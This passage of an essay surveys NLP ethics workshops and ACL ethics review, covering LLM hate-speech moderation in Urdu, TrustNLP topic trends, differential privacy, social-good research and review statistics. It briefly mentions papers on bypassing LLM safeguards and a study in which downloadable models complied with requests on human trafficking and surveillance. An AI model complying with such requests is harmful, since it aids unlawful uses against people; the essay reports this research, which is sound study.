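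Many of these don't fit the 2017 typology. A polite but false claim about a vaccine has no target and contains no insult, and a recommendation system can steer someone towards extremist videos without producing any text. The wider scope lets researchers study such things but makes the workshop's subject harder to define. In the 2026 call, WOAH's organisers admitted that there was "limited consensus" on what counts as harm. They also wrote that the field had concentrated too much on detection and widely studied languages, and too little on intervention and the experience of the people affected. Even so, new detection methods came first in their list of topics, and much of the work in the proceedings is still about detection. The two papers that won awards in 2025 were exceptions, one applying Marxist-feminist ethics to moderation and the other examining football fans' influence on online debate.

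### Language models as moderators

With large language models (LLMs), a developer can now describe the rules for detection in a sentence or two instead of collecting thousands of labelled posts. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) tested how well this works in Urdu, which has 246 million speakers. Each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled about 4,500 posts from five Urdu data sets as hate, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations.

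If a model applied the same standard in both languages, the labels would match. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most consistent model, labelled 15.9% of posts differently in the two languages, and a small version of Qwen-2.5, the least consistent, did so for 31.6%. The researchers were mainly interested in posts that a model flagged in English but passed as normal in Urdu. These made up between 2.4% of all posts (GPT-4o) and 9.9% (Qwen-2.5).

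Some of the inconsistency comes from the translations. When the researchers repeated the test on 125 posts with three of the models, labels changed for 12.0% to 15.2% of posts with Google Translate and for 19.2% to 24.8% with a weaker translation system. The headline measure also omits posts that a model wrongly passes in both languages and harmless posts that it flags only in Urdu. There may be many of the first kind, since all five models accepted 1,216 Urdu posts that human raters had labelled as hate. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of posts, but misses accounted for only 2.4 percentage points of that. The rest either switched between "hate" and "offensive" or were flagged only in Urdu. If many were flagged only in Urdu, Urdu speakers have the same problem as speakers of African-American English. Newer models have replaced all five, so the comparison between languages is more useful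 than the ranking of models.

The old problem with definitions also recurs in the instructions. The researchers defined hate as something that "targets a person or group with hatred", and offensive posts as rude but without hatred based on identity. A furious message to one person only about his driving could fit both definitions. As Kara-Isitt and colleagues note, a paper by Matteo Melis and others at the 2025 workshop found that the wording of the definition significantly changes the labels a model gives.

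Kara-Isitt and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from the workshop's first nine editions. More than 100 dealt with English and five or six with German, but none with Urdu or Bengali, even though the organisers had named Urdu in 2022 as a language in urgent need of work.

LLMs can also write abuse, and the 2025 programme included papers on bypassing their safeguards and on ranking the harmfulness of their output, subjects that TrustNLP also covers. It is less clear how much machine-written hate is in circulation. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper about moderation models, says in its ethics statement that there has been no evidence of a large surge, but it offers no measurements to support this.

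### A mentorship programme for outsiders

The workshop's growth has made it harder for the people its founders most wanted to attract to take part. Archival submissions rose from 21 in 2017 to 72 in 2025, and the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 53%. With more papers to handle, the organisers applied the submission rules more strictly, and they noticed that authors from outside NLP were having particular trouble. The rules are a plausible obstacle for a lawyer or a sociologist, since the organisers reject papers without review if the margins or font size are wrong.

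In October 2025 Calabrese, one of the organisers, asked researchers what kind of support would help (*Help Shape a Mentorship Program*, 2025). The mentorship programme opened the following March. Newcomers each proposed a project and described the guidance they needed. The organisers matched each newcomer with a mentor, who agreed to meet them at least three times. WOAH encouraged newcomers to make their mentors co-authors.

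The organisers planned to announce the matches on 25 April, two months before papers were due on 26 June. That is probably long enough to turn finished research into an acceptable NLP paper, but not to plan a joint study from scratch. Under the scheme, the newcomers also have to do the adapting, by learning to write for NLP reviewers. In 2017 the founders had instead given every paper a reviewer from another field.

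## Who took up transparency, privacy, dual use and social benefit?

TrustNLP started with transparency, PrivateNLP deals with privacy, and NLP4PI focuses on socially useful applications. Dual use doesn't seem to have a workshop of its own. NLP4PI covers its beneficial side, while ethics reviewers at the main ACL conferences do most of the checking for harmful uses. These reviewers see a small share of the papers, and only after the research is finished.

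### From explaining models to checking their answers

Five of the eight papers at the first TrustNLP, in 2021, were about explaining why a model gives the answers it does. To find out how the workshop has changed since, Gupta and colleagues sorted its 144 archival papers into six topics. They took five of the topics from two existing frameworks for testing language models and added explainability because it had dominated the early editions. Some papers fall under more than one topic, and a few fall under none.

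| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 | 38 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 29 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| All papers | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 | 144 |

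One of the organisers and two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, each labelled every paper from its title and abstract, using the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers (60%). The organiser then reviewed the other 57 with the models' labels in view and made the final decision, so the table reflects one person's judgement, with some influence from the models.

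Each model matched the organiser's first labels in more than 90% of individual decisions. However, each paper needs six yes-or-no decisions and most of the answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would match about 82% of the final labels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 for both models on privacy but only 0.53 and 0.51 on ethics and safety, so the jump in ethics and safety papers in 2026 is the least certain trend in the table.

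Truthfulness includes hallucination (fluent statements by a model that have no basis) and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). No papers covered truthfulness in 2021 and 2022, but 27 did in 2025 and 2026, about a third of the total for those two years. These papers seem to have taken up EthNLP's theme of overgeneralization, including the idea that a system should withhold doubtful answers.

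A 2025 workshop paper by Zhengyan Shi and others presents a way to detect ambiguous questions. The method compares several candidate answers and measures how much they disagree, rather than asking the model whether the question is ambiguous. For example, "When did Roosevelt become president?" has two correct answers, 1901 for Theodore and 1933 for Franklin. A system could use strong disagreement as a cue to ask which Roosevelt the user means.

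Fairness appears in every edition, but its share of papers fell from 31% in the first two editions to 16% in the last two, as the workshop grew about fivefold. Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most stable topic, which is true of the number of papers.

The number of papers on explainability fell to two in 2025 and rose to 13 in 2026. The early papers mostly explained a program's answer after it was given, for example by marking the words that led it to classify a comment as toxic. Much of the 2026 work instead belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine or change the numbers inside a model to find out how it works. Zacharie Bugaud found that changing one layer of a model easily destroys its memory of a fact but rarely corrects a wrong one. Subramanyam Sahoo and others warned that this kind of research can mislead. They found that a simple program that seemed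 to identify a model's type of reasoning from its internal state was detecting the format of the task.

### Do the topics follow the technology?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the workshop's topics lag new model capabilities. Their best evidence is from 2023, the first edition after ChatGPT's release, when truthfulness and robustness each went from no papers to six. The workshop also grew that year, but growth alone probably doesn't explain the increase. If truthfulness had been as common earlier as it was in 2023, the chance of finding no papers on it among the first 16 would have been about 2%.

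The later examples are less convincing. The organisers link renewed interest in explainability to the rise of agents and of models that handle images and sound. They also suggest that old questions return when new methods make them easier to answer, which seems the better explanation here. Companies release important models so often that almost any change of topic will follow a release, and the organisers acknowledge that they identified the pattern in retrospect.

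The organisers also compared TrustNLP with the main programmes of ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP. They searched the titles for about 30 words, such as "bias", "privacy" and "hallucination", and used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the 2,169 matching papers by topic. The mix of topics was close to TrustNLP's. Part of the resemblance could come from the search, because a topic with more search words will turn up more papers. The organisers also don't report any human check of the labels. They caution that they studied a single workshop, left out its non-archival papers and drew mainly on research about English. Still, these are now ordinary conference subjects, which ethics was not when Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL's archive ten years ago.

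The study's labels also show how TrustNLP differs from a general AI ethics venue. The label "Ethics and safety" covers how models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests. No label covers the conduct of researchers, or what companies and governments do with the technology. A 2022 paper on responsibility in outsourced AI fitted the labels so badly that Claude gave it none. TrustNLP's 2026 call invited papers on dual use, but the study has no label for that topic, so readers can't tell from it how many arrived.

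Some of the safety papers do approach dual use by testing what models will help with. In another 2026 paper, Bugaud found that freely downloadable models' compliance with requests ranged from 15% for human trafficking to 86% for designing surveillance systems. Surveillance has lawful uses, so a high rate is not necessarily a fault, but these models offer little protection against unlawful uses.

### Privacy

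Privacy accounts for only nine of TrustNLP's 144 papers, and six of those came in one year. Privacy specialists have their own workshop, PrivateNLP, which scheduled its seventh edition for 3 July 2026, the day before TrustNLP at the same conference. Its programme listed 14 talks, more than the number of privacy papers at TrustNLP in six years.

Much of the research at PrivateNLP deals with the personal information that models retain from their training data. Researchers test for this with membership inference, trying to work out whether a particular person's text was in the data. If a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients' records, just knowing that someone's record was among them reveals that the person has had cancer.

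A common defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the outcome hardly depends on any one person. For any possible result, it guarantees that

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person's data)

and the same with the two sides swapped. P stands for probability, and the developer chooses ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11%. With ε = 5, the factor can be as high as 148, which is hardly a guarantee at all. A smaller ε needs more noise, and this usually makes the model less useful.

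The formula sets an upper limit, and the actual leak may be much smaller. Franziska Boenisch, a security researcher, made this part of her subject for the 2026 keynote. Her abstract describes tests on models that organisations have adapted to their own tasks, often with sensitive data. The remaining risk varied widely with the method of adaptation and how far the new data differed from the original training data.

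PrivateNLP has also continued EthNLP's interest in removing identifying details from documents. Removing names doesn't disguise a person's writing style, and the 2026 programme included one talk on hiding that style and another on how language can reveal a writer's identity in anonymised text. Such work could help protect the anonymous dissenter in Hovy and Spruit's example of dual use.

The call for papers mentions regulation, privacy policies and what users think of privacy measures, but nearly all the 2026 talks have technical titles. ACL's *Joint Workshop on Legal and Ethical Issues in Human Language Technologies* may have suited lawyers better. Its meeting was announced for May 2026 in Palma, Spain, in combination with a workshop on anonymisation.

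### Choosing useful problems

NLP4PI focuses on which problems are worth solving, rather than the usual ethical question of which harms to avoid. A researcher can avoid every harm on EthNLP's list and still spend years on something that helps nobody. The workshop's organisers point to the United Nations' goals, such as those on poverty, hunger, health, education and climate change. They particularly want papers on neglected subjects, joint work with other fields and case studies of systems in real use.

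The organisers require every author to discuss the ethical and social implications of the work. They encourage, but do not require, a discussion of what "positive impact" means, and they do not define the term themselves. The gender bias workshop had a stricter rule, which required authors to state who suffers from a bias and how. A comparable rule here would require authors to name who benefits and explain how anyone would know that they do.

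It is hard to know whether a system does any good, and the organisers made measuring social impact their special theme for 2026. In one health study, patients understood their clinical notes better and felt more confident after GPT-4 had simplified them, but the simplified notes contained some factual errors. The system would count as a success on a test of comprehension, but to find out whether it did any good, someone would have to follow the patients and see whether the errors led to bad decisions.

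It is also unclear how much work of this kind exists. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at EACL, divided the subject into nine domains: healthcare, education, poverty, peacebuilding, environmental protection, inclusion and inequality, online harms, misinformation, and AI harms. The survey used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to label 47,078 conference and workshop papers from 2019 to 2024 with every domain that seemed relevant, based on their titles and available abstracts. The model assigned 36,030 papers, or 76.5%, to at least one domain.

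Other counts are far lower. One researcher went through the 570 long papers at ACL 2020 for *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) and found a clear social benefit in 89 of them, or 16%. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of almost 20% for recent papers in the ACL Anthology.

The 76.5% figure is not a credible measure of work for social good. Karamolegkou and colleagues told the model that the AI harms domain included improvements in "transparency, accountability, and fairness", so a paper on explaining a spelling checker's suggestions might count. They also don't report comparing the model's domain labels with human ones. Their ranking of the domains is probably more reliable than the total, because a model that labels too generously can still distinguish domains with many papers from those with almost none.

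AI harms and inclusion attract the most papers, while poverty, peacebuilding and environmental protection get little attention. The first two are largely about preventing harm or unfairness, so much of the work labelled "social good" belongs to EthNLP's old agenda. The survey also found relatively more work on online harms and misinformation in workshops than at conferences. Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that research on sensitive subjects starts in workshops and moves to conferences as it matures. A simpler explanation is that workshops like WOAH exist for these subjects.

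Some neglect may be reasonable. People rarely state their income in writing, so researchers who study poverty through text have to rely on substitutes such as education or average local income. A survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues found that most studies on detecting poverty used satellite images or data from advertising platforms instead of text. Nearly 700 million people live on less than $2.15 a day, but the scale of poverty doesn't make text a good way to detect it. The survey also proposes translating information about benefits for people who can't read the official language, which seems a better use of NLP.

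Counting ACL papers also misses most work that applies NLP to social problems. LeFevre and colleagues found that the vast majority of it comes from people outside the ACL community who publish in other venues. Even regular ACL authors were much more likely to address such problems when they published elsewhere. These findings support NLP4PI's call for joint work with other fields, but a doctor with a useful system may see little reason to present it at an NLP workshop.

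### Ethics review and harmful uses

Ethics review is more directly linked to EthNLP than TrustNLP, PrivateNLP or NLP4PI are. In March 2020 the ACL adopted the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and later that year EMNLP became the first ACL conference to refer to the code in its call for papers and its reviewing. Hovy was one of EMNLP's two ethics chairs. In the 2021 report on NAACL's ethics review, the review's chairs, Karën Fort and Emily Bender, named the two EthNLP workshops among the forerunners.

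At NAACL 2021, ordinary reviewers flagged 156 submissions for ethical concerns. Fort and Bender removed the unjustified flags and sent 113 papers to a committee of 38 people from 22 countries. Each paper got two ethics reviewers, neither from the authors' country. Of 30 papers that could still be accepted, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four.

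The programme chairs had the final say and conditionally accepted seven papers, six of which NAACL published. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions concerned procedures for research on human subjects. This suggests that reviewers acted more on how authors had done their research than on what others might do with the results.

Ethics chairs have since recorded their figures in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, from which this table takes the more complete entries:

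| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The chairs did not all count the same way. NAACL's last two figures are recommendations, and the 51 for ACL 2024 includes papers with only minor problems. The record also doesn't include reasons for the rejections, so it can't show how often reviewers rejected papers because of possible misuse.

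Most papers now go through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that the conferences share. A reviewer or editor with an ethical concern flags the paper and gives a reason. The ethics chairs discard unfounded flags and assign each remaining paper to an ethics reviewer, who explains the problem in terms of the code and suggests a remedy. About 4% of past submissions had a full ethics review, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, and one ethics reviewer per paper is now considered enough. Authors must also fill in a checklist, which ACL Rolling Review made compulsory in preparation for NAACL 2022. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* says the checklist is meant to encourage good practice in ethics and reproducibility.

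ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists dual use first among its examples of problems. A sample review deals with a system that could identify people, rightly or wrongly, as gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and suggests that the authors promise not to release their model, data or code. But a published paper would still describe the method, so someone with similar data could rebuild the system.

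Other rules make reviewers less likely to intervene. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, tell reviewers that a data set on a sensitive topic doesn't need a full review merely because it might have a dual use. This is sensible, since almost any language technology can be misused and the ethics chairs were already dealing with many unfounded flags. The ACL's recommendations go further in one place and limit the chairs to problems in "the execution of the research", although they also list dual use among the things to check. On a strict reading of that phrase, reviewers could object to underpaid annotators but not to what a police force might do with the finished system.

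The definition of a substantial problem is also narrow. ACL Rolling Review requires an "increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of NLP research. This keeps reviewers from imposing their personal views, but it also shields anything the field already does routinely from objection. If many researchers build tools that could help governments monitor their citizens, one more such tool is within the norms. EthNLP's agenda had allowed for a broader debate about whether the norms themselves were acceptable.

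Even when reviewers raise a concern, it may not reach the people who make the decisions. At EACL 2026, 49 papers had an ethics review and none was conditionally accepted. Nedjma Ousidhoum, the ethics chair, said she first met the programme chairs after authors had received their decisions, though some area chairs may have taken the ethics reviews into account.
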